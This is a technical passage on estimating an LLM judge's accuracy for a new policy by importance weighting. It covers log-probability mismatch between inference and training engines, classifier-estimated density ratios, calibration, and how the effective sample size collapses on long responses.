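Errors of this size do occur, and the best evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Laboratories usually sample responses with an inference engine such as vLLM and compute training updates with a training engine such as FSDP. Both engines load the same model, and the update requires the ratio of the probabilities they compute. The studies below measured token probabilities and training stability, and none tested judge accuracy, but a developer who samples an audit set on one engine and scores it on another faces the same discrepancy between engines.

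Yao, Liu and colleagues raised the problem in 2025, in work also presented as *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*. They found that vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 while FSDP gave the same tokens a probability of 0, with identical model parameters. One such token would make the whole response's weight zero or infinite, depending on whether the 0 is in the numerator or the denominator.

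Most differences are far smaller. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the two engines' log-probabilities during a training run. The average difference was small, but the largest in a batch could come close to 1 nat, enough for a single token to multiply a response's weight by nearly 2.7. In one sentence from an 8-billion-parameter model, the two engines assigned the highest probability to different next words.

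The paper traces these differences to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total depends on the order of the terms. Engines split up the calculation differently, and even a single engine may use a different order when the number of requests it is handling changes. The same server can therefore give the same text slightly different log-probabilities at different times.

The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. A rounding difference can change which experts the model selects, which makes the rest of the calculation diverge. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the discrepancies stayed close to zero in an ordinary dense model but had a heavy tail in a mixture-of-experts model. In one such model after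 training, the squared ratio for a single token averaged more than 20, where perfect agreement would give 1. The normal approximation behind the table is too optimistic for errors like these.

Yu and colleagues also show that differences between engines affect low-probability tokens most. If one engine gives the sampled token a probability p and the other engine's log-odds for that token differ by ε, the ratio of the two probabilities is p + (1 − p)e^ε. With ε at 0.1, the ratio is off by 0.1% for a token with p = 0.99 and by 9% for one with p = 0.1. In their measurements, the size of ε hardly depended on p. An essay or a story should therefore accumulate more error than boilerplate code of the same length, because many words could come next and each tends to have a lower probability.

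The mismatch has engineering remedies. In the zero-mismatch study, an inference engine that used the training engine's calculations in a fixed order produced log-probabilities that matched the training engine's to the last bit. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists two other remedies. One is to record which experts the model used during sampling and reuse them during scoring. The other is to run both engines in FP16, a 16-bit number format that rounds more finely than the usual BF16.

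A developer who can't remove the discrepancy can at least measure it. Li and colleagues split the log ratio into two parts with the help of a third log-probability, that of the old model on the scoring engine:

log π1(scored) − log π0(sampled) = [log π1(scored) − log π0(scored)] + [log π0(scored) − log π0(sampled)].

The first bracket is the change of policy and the second is numerical error. In their experiments, the numerical error stayed roughly constant during training, so measuring it on the old policy may still give a fair estimate for later checkpoints.

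Whether the developer should keep the second bracket in the weight depends on how similar the two policies are. The log-probability recorded at sampling is the correct denominator, but the numerator comes from the scoring engine and has its own error. If the two policies are nearly the same model, the scoring engine probably makes similar errors on both, so using it to score both lets the errors cancel. If the models are unrelated, the errors won't match, and the recorded denominator is the better choice.

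### The Arena benchmark and its clone

Landesberg and Narayan's Chatbot Arena benchmark (December 2025, revised January 2026) is the most direct test of such weights on ordinary chat responses. They began with 5,000 opening messages in English and had five policies answer each one.

| Policy | Model | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base (the old policy) | Llama 3.3 70B | Standard |
| Clone | Llama 3.3 70B, different random seed | Standard |
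| Premium | Llama 3.1 405B | Standard |
| Parallel universe | Llama 3.3 70B | Asks the model to imagine several responses and pick the most helpful |
| Unhelpful | Llama 3.3 70B | Asks the model to confuse and mislead |

All five ran on one hosting service, Fireworks AI, at temperature 0.7 and without top-p or top-k truncation. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, was the judge, and GPT-5 graded every response from 0 to 100 in place of human annotators. Scoring failures eliminated 39 prompts, 11 because the base policy's log-probabilities failed a consistency check and 28 because a target policy's were missing, which left 4,961 prompts.

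The benchmark's target is policy value, a policy's average grade from GPT-5, rather than judge accuracy. An estimate of judge accuracy on the same responses would have used the same weights, because they depend only on the policies and the text.

The clone tests the scoring. A random seed affects which response a model draws but not the probabilities, so every weight should be 1 and the effective sample size should be 100%. Landesberg and Narayan found 26%, which makes the 4,961 responses equivalent to about 1,300 unweighted ones. If a judge were right 84% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy would double from 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The effective sample size was below 1% for the other three policies, so the scoring did reflect the clone's similarity to the base policy.

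Landesberg and Narayan suggest several causes: mismatched tokenisation, differences between the conditions of sampling and scoring, and a hosting service that returns slightly different numbers for the same request, including rounding differences in the summed log-probabilities. The first two fit less well, because if the same procedure scored both the base policy and the clone, a wrong token split or temperature would change both log-probabilities equally and leave the weight at 1. Something must have differed between the two scorings, probably because the hosting service returned different numbers or because the denominator came from a different step than the numerator.

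The 26% figure also doesn't show how the errors were distributed. If they were roughly normal, each response's log weight was off by about 1.2 nats, or 0.05 nats a token for a 500-token response. But a single response with a weight of 122 among 4,960 correct weights would also give 26%. The clone's weights did have a heavy tail, so a few badly scored responses may account for much of the loss. A developer can inspect and rescore a few responses, whereas errors spread over the whole audit set require a more consistent engine.

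Any developer can run the clone test by scoring the audit set twice with the old policy and treating the second set of scores as a new policy's. The two scorings need to be as far apart in time as those in the real comparison, since two requests a second apart may reach the same machine under the same load. The documentation of Swift, a training framework, describes a similar diagnostic that logs the effective sample size, with a value of 1 when all the weights are equal. Under Landesberg and Narayan's protocol, repeated scorings of a text should agree to within 10⁻⁷, and the log-probability of the prompt plus that of the response should equal the log-probability of the two together.

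The weights can still be wrong even if the clone result is perfect. An error that affects both scorings equally, such as using the wrong temperature, cancels for a clone but not for two different policies. To catch such errors, the developer can compare the old policy's scored log-probabilities with those the sampler recorded.

### Access to log-probabilities

The numerator of the ratio is the new policy's probability for the old policy's text, so the procedure needs an interface that scores text the model did not write. An interface that returns log-probabilities only for the tokens it has just generated can supply only the denominator. According to Landesberg and Narayan's January 2026 revision, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer the required scoring for their chat models. Among the companies that host open-weight models, Fireworks AI was the only one they found to offer it reliably.

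The method therefore suits a developer who has the weights of both policies, such as a laboratory comparing two checkpoints of its own model. That developer can fix the engine, the number format and the batch size, and save the sampler's log-probabilities from the start. A company replacing one commercial model with another usually has only the text they produce, and has to estimate the density ratio from that.

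## Density ratios from a trained classifier

A developer who has only text from the two policies can estimate the density ratio by training a classifier to tell their outputs apart. If the new policy produces a certain kind of answer far more often than the old one, a good classifier will assign such an answer a high probability of coming from the new policy. A short formula converts that probability into a weight.

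### From a probability to a weight

Suppose the developer pools n0 outputs of the old policy with n1 outputs of the new one. On average, the pool contains n0 × P0(t) copies of item t from the old policy and n1 × P1(t) from the new one. Let q be the probability that an item in the pool came from the new policy, given its text. By Bayes' rule,

q = n1 P1(t) / [n0 P0(t) + n1 P1(t)].

The probability that it came from the old policy, 1 − q, has the same denominator with n0 P0(t) on top. Dividing the first by the second gives q/(1 − q) = (n1/n0) × P1(t)/P0(t), so

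w = (n0/n1) × q/(1 − q).

*Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) derives the formula this way and points out that it requires neither P0(t) nor P1(t). This makes it attractive for text. According to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (Sugiyama et al.), estimating each distribution from samples and then dividing tends to work poorly in high dimensions because density estimation is itself hard.

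In the running example, 1,000 outputs from each policy would include 200 long answers from the old policy and 700 from the new one. A long answer has q = 700/900 = 0.78 and a weight of 3.5, as before. If the developer generated 4,000 outputs from the new policy instead, q would rise to 0.93 and q/(1 − q) to 14, and multiplying by n0/n1 = 1/4 would again give a weight of 3.5. This factor cancels in the self-normalised estimate, but the developer needs it to check that the weights average 1.

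Since the classifier learns from finished outputs, the developer doesn't have to match temperatures, chat templates or tokenisers. The classifier also accounts for safety filters, as long as the training outputs went through them. Hidden reasoning causes less trouble too, because a classifier that takes only the answer as input estimates the answer's own ratio, r(y). If two policies differ only in how long they reason, the classifier will give every answer a weight close to 1.

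### Training the classifier

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect unlabelled outputs of both policies on the same prompts.
2. Choose which features of the text the classifier will use.
3. Train it on some of the prompts and compute q for the audit responses to the others.
4. Calibrate q on outputs that the classifier was not trained on.
5. Convert q to weights, correcting for the numbers of outputs.
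6. Check that the weights average 1 and reproduce the new policy's average features.

If the two sets of outputs answer different prompts, the classifier will use the prompts' topics to tell them apart, and its weights will combine the prompt ratio with the response ratio. These combined weights are useful only when the judge will be used on the new prompts. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately trains the classifier on prompts alone to adjust for a new subject area.

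Researchers usually build the classifier's features from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning. *Text-Transport* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2023) fed sentence embeddings to a logistic regression. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) embedded each prompt together with its response and compressed the result to 15 numbers. With any such features, the best possible classifier estimates the average full-text weight among old outputs that share the same features. These averages vary less than the full-text weights, but using them biases the accuracy estimate if the judge's accuracy depends on something the features leave out.

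The third step, cross-fitting, is needed because a flexible classifier can memorise its training data. It would then give every old output in the audit set a q near 0, making all the weights far too small. Guerdan and colleagues split the labelled data into several folds and compute each fold's weights with a model trained on the others. If each prompt has an answer from both policies, both answers should go in the same fold. Otherwise, a classifier that had memorised the old answer's prompt would be more likely to mistake the new answer for an old one. If a developer can still run the old policy, it is simpler to generate extra outputs from it for training and leave the audit set out of training.

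Calibration matters because the formula uses q as a probability, and a classifier can rank outputs perfectly while its probabilities are wrong. Platt scaling can correct this by fitting a slope and an intercept to the classifier's log-odds on held-out outputs. A fitted slope of 0.5 means the classifier was overconfident. With that slope, an intercept of 0 and equal numbers of outputs from the two policies, a weight of 49 becomes √49 = 7.

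### Weights near certainty

Small errors in q matter most when q is close to 1. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the weight from 1 to 1.04, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the weight from 49 to 99. Suppose ten of the 1,000 answers in an audit set contain a table of figures, and the new policy includes such a table in 49% of its answers. The judge is right on five of those ten answers and on 85% of the rest. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of old and new outputs, the correct q for an answer with a table is 0.98. In the rows below, this q varies and the other weights stay at their correct values.

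| q for answers with a table | Weight | Average weight over the audit set | Estimated judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 24 | 0.75 | 74% |
| 0.98 (correct) | 49 | 1.00 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.50 | 62% |

Both errors show up in the average weight here. Calibration may not prevent them, because it depends on the few old outputs that resemble new ones. If 100 of 1,000 new outputs belong to a group whose true weight is 99, a sample of 1,000 old outputs contains one member of that group on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. We then can't use the held-out data to tell a weight of 99 from one of 999.

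An average weight of 1 also doesn't show that the weights are right, since errors on different kinds of text can cancel. The developer should compare weighted averages over the old outputs with plain averages over the new ones, such as average length or the share containing code. The judge's verdicts are especially useful here because the judge is easy to run on new outputs. In the running example, the judge passes 78% of the old answers. Weighting raises this to 79%, which matches its pass rate on the new policy's answers. A more demanding check is to train a second classifier to distinguish the weighted old outputs from the new ones. If the weights are right, it should do no better than chance.

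### Policies that are easy to tell apart

The better a classifier separates the two policies, the less useful its weights are. The usual measure of separation is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen new output gets a higher q than a randomly chosen old one. It is 0.5 for identical policies and 1 for policies the classifier separates perfectly.

If the log density ratio is normally distributed, the AUC determines the effective sample size after weighting. Let the log ratio have variance s². Its mean under the old policy must be −s²/2 because the weights average 1. Its mean under the new policy is then s²/2, which is the KL divergence. A random new output's log ratio exceeds a random old one's by s² on average, with variance 2s², so the AUC is Φ(√KL), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The effective sample size, as a share of the audit set, is e^(−s²), or e^(−2KL).

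| KL divergence (nats) | AUC | Effective sample size | Out of 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 82% | 819 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 13.5% | 135 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.25% | 2 or 3 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.005% | Less than 1 |

If the classifier distinguishes the old policy's outputs from the new policy's with an AUC of 0.84, which would be a mediocre score for most classifiers, importance weighting reduces the effective sample size to about one seventh of the number of labels.

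Language models are often much easier to tell apart than that. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) generated 11,000 outputs from each of several models and fine-tuned a text-embedding model to identify which model wrote each output. The last column below shows the effective sample sizes implied by the classifier's accuracies on pairs of models, again assuming normal log ratios.

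| Outputs compared | Classifier accuracy | Implied effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain sampling and top-p sampling | 51.0% | Nearly 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | 63.1% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 72B | 85.5% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before and after post-training | 96.8% | About one in a million |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.3% | Less than one in a billion |

These figures are rough, especially in the lower rows, where they depend on the far tails. They still suggest that when one company's model replaces another's, almost none of the old model's outputs are useful for reweighting. A developer comparing two nearby checkpoints should do better than the fourth row suggests, because post-training changes a model far more than a few more steps of reinforcement learning do. The task also matters. When models only polished existing abstracts, a classifier in *Beyond Via*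 (2026) told pairs of models apart with only about 80% to 90% accuracy, perhaps because the original text limited what each model could change.

Many of the differences between the models' responses may not affect the judge's accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that shuffling the words of each response hardly reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying which model wrote it, so most of that accuracy comes from word choice alone. If one policy opens with "Certainly!" and the other with "Sure!", a classifier can separate them almost perfectly, although the judge may be equally accurate on both. This is a reason to leave stylistic details out of the classifier's features, but the developer then has to know that they don't affect the judge's accuracy.

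When separation is nearly complete, the classifier also estimates the ratio badly. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the density-chasm problem and reports that it appears once the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats. The cause is the logistic loss usually used to train classifiers. For an output from the new policy, the loss is about 0.001 if the estimated ratio is 1,000 and 0.000001 if it is a million, so correcting a wrong ratio barely reduces the loss. In the paper's example, a one-parameter classifier could represent the true ratio exactly, but its estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples, and the error shrank only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

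### Regularised classifiers

A poor classifier can make two policies look more alike than they are. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a classifier using BERT, an older embedding model, identified which of four base models had produced an output 66.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for one using a newer embedding model. A developer who used BERT would get more even weights and a larger effective sample size from the same outputs.

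Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a classifier's coefficients small, can also make the weights nearly equal, even when the classifier's ranking is perfect. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction to an AI judge's confidence scores, fitted on one task, would work on another. Their tasks included mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. To reweight the first task's items, they trained a regularised logistic regression on the words of 24 questions from the first task and 16 from the second. The median AUC was 1.0, so the tasks barely overlapped, if at all. Yet after clipping, which limits extreme values, the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, and the weighting changed nothing.

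This can happen because the AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If every question from the first task gets a q between 0.36 and 0.40 and every question from the second gets a higher one, the AUC is 1, but the weights range only from 0.84 to 1. A developer who looked only at the effective sample size would conclude that the two tasks were almost the same. They could detect the problem by also checking the AUC, since an AUC of 0.96 or more should come with a tiny effective sample size. They could also check the weighted averages of the features, which would hardly have moved towards the second task.

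Afrin and Shihab took their labels from fixed rules, such as matching the final number, and measured calibration, not agreement with people. Their weighting code did work on shifts they constructed, which suggests that the text features caused the failure. They also warn that when estimated weights fail to correct a result, the labels' relationship to the text has not necessarily changed, because lack of overlap, a badly specified ratio or too little data would produce the same failure.

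### Fitting the ratio directly

Several methods fit a function ŵ(t) directly to the density ratio instead of using the classifier's probability. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) presents KLIEP, which chooses ŵ so that the reweighted old distribution is as close as possible to the new one in KL divergence. It does this by maximising the average of log ŵ over the new outputs while keeping the average of ŵ over the old outputs at 1. This constraint builds in the check on the average weight. The developer can compare settings by the average of log ŵ on held-out new outputs.

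Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, minimise the squared error of the weights instead. The true weights are unknown, but expanding the square leaves only terms that the developer can estimate from samples:

½ E0[(ŵ − w)²] = ½ E0[ŵ²] − E1[ŵ] + a constant,

where E1 is an average over the new policy's outputs. The middle term follows from the reweighting identity, since E0[wŵ] = E1[ŵ]. For a long answer in the running example, the expression is ½ × 0.2 × ŵ² − 0.7 × ŵ, which is smallest at ŵ = 3.5. The method, called uLSIF, has a closed-form solution, and so does its leave-one-out error, which makes it fast to tune.

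The classifier, KLIEP and uLSIF give the same weights when there are only two kinds of answer. They differ when the model is too simple or there is too little data, because their losses penalise different errors most heavily. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) notes that common classifier losses emphasise accuracy on small ratios, even though large ones matter most in many applications, and proposes losses that emphasise the large ones. For judge accuracy, an error on an answer with a weight of 49 does far more harm than one on an answer with a weight of 0.1.

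The best evidence on direct fitting with language-model text comes from Guerdan and colleagues. They estimated average human ratings rather than judge accuracy, using ratings of one set of conversations to estimate the average for another. Their doubly robust estimate combines a model's predicted ratings with a weighted correction for its errors. They separately learned the density ratio and the probability that each rating was completed in one version, and fitted the combined weight directly in the other. When every rating is complete, their direct objective is the same as uLSIF's. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings by people, the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true average 32% of the time with separately learned weights and 86% of the time with directly fitted ones. On PRISM conversations, which GPT-5 rated in place of people, the figures were 82% and 93%. Some of the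 gain may come from fitting one function instead of two.

Weighting without the predictive model did badly in the same experiments. Its intervals contained the true value 7% of the time on DICES and never on PRISM, where its average error was 25 points on a 100-point scale. The unweighted average of the old ratings was off by 1.3 points. Guerdan and colleagues used the plain estimator, so weights that averaged well above or below 1 could have caused an error as large as 25 points. Self-normalising the weights would have removed any error from that source.

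### Relative ratios, chains and balancing

Large weights are hard to estimate, so one option is to aim for a quantity that can't become large. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) replaces P0 in the denominator with a mixture of both distributions:

w_α = P1 / [(1 − α) P0 + α P1] = w / (1 − α + αw).

This relative ratio never exceeds 1/α. With α = 0.1, the weights of 24, 49 and 99 in the earlier table become 7.3, 8.4 and 9.2, so an error in q near 1 has little effect on the weight. *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) shows that fitting the relative ratio requires only a small change to uLSIF.

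The relative ratio biases the estimate towards the old policy. In the running example, the weights become 0.4 for short answers and 2.8 for long ones, and the self-normalised estimate of judge accuracy is 71% instead of 69%. The relative ratio would be exactly right if the audit set were pooled, with a share α of its human labels coming from the new policy's outputs. Without such labels, it is a compromise. Researchers also use it when they reweight data to train reward models.

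Telescoping, Rhodes and colleagues' answer to the density chasm, breaks a large ratio into several small ones:

P1/P0 = (P1/Q1) × (Q1/Q2) × … × (Qm/P0).

Each Q is an intermediate distribution close enough to its neighbours that a classifier struggles to tell them apart. The developer trains a classifier for each neighbouring pair and multiplies the resulting ratios. For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues create the intermediate samples by joining part of one sample to part of another. Doing this with two answers would usually produce nonsense that a classifier could easily spot. Checkpoints saved between the old and the new policy seem a more natural choice, if the developer has them.

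Each ratio in the chain must also be accurate on the old outputs, although most of the classifiers were trained on text from elsewhere in the chain. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this a problem in their experiments. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) uses a single multi-class classifier instead.

Telescoping improves the estimate of the ratio but can't create overlap. Suppose the log ratios are normal and the KL divergence is 16 nats. Three evenly spaced intermediate distributions can reduce the divergence at each of the four steps to 1 nat, which is small enough for a classifier to estimate the ratio. Even if the product of the four estimates is exact, the effective sample size is e^(−32) times the size of the audit set, so the audit labels are effectively unusable.

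Moment balancing chooses weights directly, without estimating a density ratio, so that the old outputs' weighted average features match the new policy's averages. Kernel mean matching, the version that Bickel and colleagues describe, keeps each weight between 0 and a chosen maximum and requires the weights to average close to 1. Matching the averages of a few features ensures only that those averages agree, but matching a sufficiently rich set amounts to matching the whole distribution. One advantage is that some failures are obvious from the gap that remains between the averages. For example, if the new policy's answers average 900 tokens and the longest old answer has 800, no set of weights can match the average length.

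### Log-probabilities compared with a classifier

Lin and colleagues compared the two approaches on human-written text. They used readers' responses to one collection of texts to estimate the average response to another, so their results don't measure judge accuracy. For the log-probability weights, they prompted GPT-3 to imitate each collection and recorded the probability it gave each text. The errors below are in standard deviations of the readers' responses, and the baseline is a model trained on the first collection and used to predict responses to the second.

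| Data | Baseline | Classifier weights | GPT-3 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone of sentences | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Hate speech, from Reddit to Gab | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.94 |

Neither approach did better on both datasets. The GPT-3 weights covered a much wider range, which made the estimates less stable, and on hate speech the confidence interval was wide enough to include both the old and the new average. A developer who can run both policies can compute their actual probabilities instead of approximating them, so the comparison probably understates how accurate log-probability weights can be. The instability would probably remain, because it comes from dividing very small probabilities.

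The two approaches can also disagree when the policies are practically the same. For example, if only the new policy uses top-p sampling, almost every long response in the audit set has an exact log-probability weight of zero, because it contains at least one word that top-p sampling would exclude. Sun and colleagues' classifier could hardly distinguish the two policies' outputs, so its weights would all be close to 1. The classifier's weights are probably more useful for estimating judge accuracy, since an occasional unlikely word should seldom change whether the judge agrees with a person.

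A developer with access to log-probabilities can combine the approaches by using the total log ratio as the input to a logistic regression. If the log ratios are exact, the fitted slope will be close to 1. Random scoring errors push it below 1, and the regression then shrinks the weights to compensate.

| | Log-probability weights | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | An interface that scores existing text under both policies | Outputs of both policies on the same prompts |
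| Main sources of error | Mismatched sampling settings, and numerical errors that add up over the tokens | Too few outputs, missing features, and poor calibration when q is near 1 |
| Variance | High on long responses, because every token contributes | Usually lower, because only differences in the chosen features contribute |
| Behaviour without overlap | A few responses take almost all the weight, and the effective sample size collapses | The weights fall towards zero, or regularisation keeps them even and hides the problem |

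## Loss of effective sample size on long text

A weight based on a whole response depends on every token in it, including the many that make no difference to the judge. Each token adds some variation to the weights, and on long responses this builds up until the estimate depends mostly on a few labels, even if the developer has computed every probability exactly.

### From uneven weights to effective labels

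The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². Dividing the top and the bottom by n² turns both sums into averages, so ESS/n is the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight. As the audit set grows, the average weight approaches 1 and the average squared weight approaches E0[w²]. Since χ² is the variance of w, E0[w²] = 1 + χ², and therefore

ESS/n → 1/(1 + χ²).

In the running example χ² is 1.56, so the fraction is 39% and 1,000 labels are worth about 390.

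If the weights are unrelated to how often the judge errs, the standard error of the estimated accuracy A is √(A(1 − A)/ESS), where ESS is the effective sample size. With A = 0.69 and 390 effective labels, the formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points. The exact standard error was 2.5 points, because the judge's verdicts are least predictable on the long answers, which also have the largest weights. At an accuracy of 0.8, the standard error is 2 points with 400 effective labels and 8 points with 25. With 25 effective labels, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 96%, too wide to tell a good judge from a mediocre one.

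### How the loss grows with length

The log weight of a response is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, and the KL divergence is the average of that sum over the new policy's outputs. The divergence therefore adds up over tokens. If it is 0.01 nats per token, it reaches 1 nat over 100 tokens and 10 nats over 1,000.

A sum of many small terms is often close to normal. Recall that normal log weights with variance s² have a mean of −s²/2 under the old policy, and that KL is s²/2. The average squared weight is then

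E0[w²] = E0[exp(2 log w)] = exp(−s² + 2s²) = exp(s²) = exp(2·KL),

so ESS/n = exp(−2·KL). The KL in the exponent grows in proportion to length, so the effective sample size shrinks exponentially.

The table applies this formula to an audit set of 5,000 items at 0.01 nats per token. The standard errors are for an accuracy of 80%. The last column covers pairs in which both answers come from the new policy.

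| Tokens per answer | KL (nats) | Effective labels | Standard error | Effective labels for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 | 2,744 | 0.8 points | 1,506 |
| 100 | 1 | 677 | 1.5 points | 92 |
| 300 | 3 | 12 | 11 points | Less than 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | None | No usable estimate | None |

A divergence of 0.01 nats per token is small. For example, if every token is a choice between two words, and the old policy picks them with probabilities of 50% and 50% and the new policy with 57% and 43%, the divergence is 0.0098 nats per token. The exact effective sample size after 100 tokens is 14.4% of the actual sample size, and the normal formula gives 14.0%.

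At 1,000 tokens, getting 400 effective labels would require nearly 200 billion real ones, so collecting more labels is not realistic. The policies have to be closer together. To get 400 effective labels from 5,000, the KL over the whole response can be at most 1.26 nats. For a 1,000-token answer, that allows 0.0013 nats per token, which in the two-word example means moving one word's probability from 50% to only 52.5%.

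Pairs of answers lose more effective sample size than single answers because a pair's weight is the product of two independent ratios. The average squared weight and the fraction of labels that remains are both the squares of their single-answer values, so a fraction of 13.5% falls to 1.8%. The loss is smaller when the new policy's answer is compared with the old policy's, because the weight is the average of the two ratios. The remaining fraction is then 1/(1 + χ²/2), and 5,000 pairs of 100-token answers have an effective sample size of about 1,190.

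Audit sets usually mix lengths, and the long answers cause most of the estimate's variance. Suppose half of the 5,000 answers have 100 tokens and half have 300, in the same proportions under both policies. The whole set then has about 24 effective labels, far below the midpoint between 677, the figure if all the answers were short, and 12, the figure if all were long. A developer who analyses the two lengths separately has about 338 effective labels for the short answers and 6 for the long ones. They could report the judge's accuracy on short answers with a standard error of 2.2 points and say that its accuracy on long ones is unknown.

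Landesberg and Narayan simulated this effect with exact weights. They generated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, with three sizes of shift between the policies, and estimated the new policy's average outcome. For the two larger shifts, the weighted estimate's error grew from about 0.02 on the shortest sequences to about 0.5 on the longest. Scoring fresh outputs directly gave an error of about 0.01 at every length. The outcome depended only on the first token, so every later token only added noise to the weight. A weight based on the first token alone would have avoided the problem.

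### Where real policies fall

A developer who can score text under both policies can estimate the KL divergence without human labels by generating outputs from the new policy and averaging their log weights. Even when the divergence is 10 nats, 1,000 outputs give a standard error of only about 0.14 nats. Many training runs already log a KL divergence for their penalty, but it is usually measured from the initial model. That figure belongs in the table only if the initial model also wrote the audit set, and a per-token average must first be multiplied by the length in tokens.

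Classifiers that tell two models' outputs apart give a rough estimate of the divergence between public models. Under the normal formula, the accuracies that Sun and colleagues reported imply about 7 nats between Qwen2.5 7B before and after post-training, and about 12 nats between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The divergence over the full text is probably larger, because a classifier can miss some differences. Both estimates already exceed the divergence in the table's 300-token row.

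### How many labels the estimate needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that a sample of about exp(KL) is necessary and sufficient when log w stays close to its average under the new policy. At 10 nats, that is about 22,000 labels, compared with 485 million under the exp(2·KL) growth that the variance formula suggests.

Their theorem has two halves. If n = exp(KL + t), the plain estimate of a quantity between 0 and 1 has an average absolute error of at most

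e^(−t/4) + 2√P1(log w > KL + t/2),

where P1 is the probability under the new policy. If n = exp(KL − t), the chance that the weights in the sample average even one half is at most

e^(−t/2) + 2 P1(log w ≤ KL − t/2).

Both expressions become small once t is much larger than the usual fluctuations of log w. An audit set therefore gives a good estimate if its size is well above exp(KL), but if its size is well below exp(KL), the weights almost certainly average much less than 1.

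Self-normalising the estimate doesn't remove the lower limit. Chatterjee and Diaconis show this with a quantity that equals 1 on texts with small weights and 0 on texts with large ones. The equivalent judge is right on the texts the old policy tends to write and wrong on those the new policy tends to write. Its true accuracy can be close to zero, but with too few labels the estimate will almost always be 100%. Few judges are that bad, but training a policy on a judge's scores pushes in this direction.

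The two requirements differ because the variance depends heavily on texts that hardly affect accuracy. The average squared weight under the old policy equals the average weight under the new one (E0[w²] = E1[w]). At 10 nats, a typical text from the new policy has a weight of about e¹⁰, and the old policy writes such texts about once in e¹⁰ attempts, so the audit set needs about e¹⁰ texts to contain one. The average weight under the new policy is much higher, e²⁰. Half of that average comes from texts with weights above e³⁰, which make up about 4 in a million of the new policy's outputs. Leaving them out could change the judge's accuracy by at most 0.0004 percentage points. They inflate the variance because a single one would dominate the estimate from any sample that included it.

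Chatterjee and Diaconis use coin flips to illustrate the gap between the two estimates of required sample size. For 100 flips of a fair coin, reweighted to a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so exp(KL) gives about 3,700 samples. The variance calculation gives about 2.8 million.

A precise estimate can require more than exp(KL) labels, since the fluctuations of log w can be large. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) give an exact condition for an estimate of an event's probability to converge to the true value. For judge accuracy, the event is a correct verdict. The estimate converges if and only if the weight of an item drawn from the new policy, among those where the event occurs, becomes negligible compared with n. If the fluctuations of log w have no upper limit, log n must exceed KL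 by much more than their typical size.

If the log weights are normally distributed, their standard deviation is √(2·KL), or 4.5 when the KL divergence is 10 nats. An audit set of e¹⁰ labels is then too small, because half of the new policy's outputs would have weights larger than the number of labels. Reducing that share to about 2% takes nearly 170 million labels, which is two standard deviations higher on the log scale. This is fewer than the variance calculation requires, but still more than any developer has.

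The two calculations sometimes agree. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) analysed samplers that aim directly at a rare event. As the event became rarer, the variance and the KL divergence gave the same growth rate for the required sample size, though with different constants and assumptions.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) uses the inequality KL ≤ log(1 + χ²), which holds even if the log weights are not normal. It follows from E1[w] = 1 + χ², because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. ESS/n therefore cannot exceed exp(−KL) in the limit of large n. For the 5,000 labels in the table, the ceiling is 1,839 effective labels at 100 tokens, 249 at 300 and less than 1 at 1,000. The normal formula may understate the effective sample size at 300 tokens, but at 1,000 the estimate would be unusable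 under any distribution of the weights with the same KL.

Sanz-Alonso also suggests another effective sample size for weights with infinite variance. It is n divided by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. In the running example it is 56% of the audit set, compared with 39% for the usual measure. A few huge weights affect it less, but a developer can't use it in the standard error formula.

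### Best-of-n selection

Some shifts are much milder than the normal formula suggests. In best-of-n selection, a system draws several answers from the old policy and shows the user only the one with the highest score. The new policy is the old policy plus this selection step. Let m be the number of answers drawn, since n is already the number of labels, and let F be an answer's rank among the old policy's answers to the same prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest.

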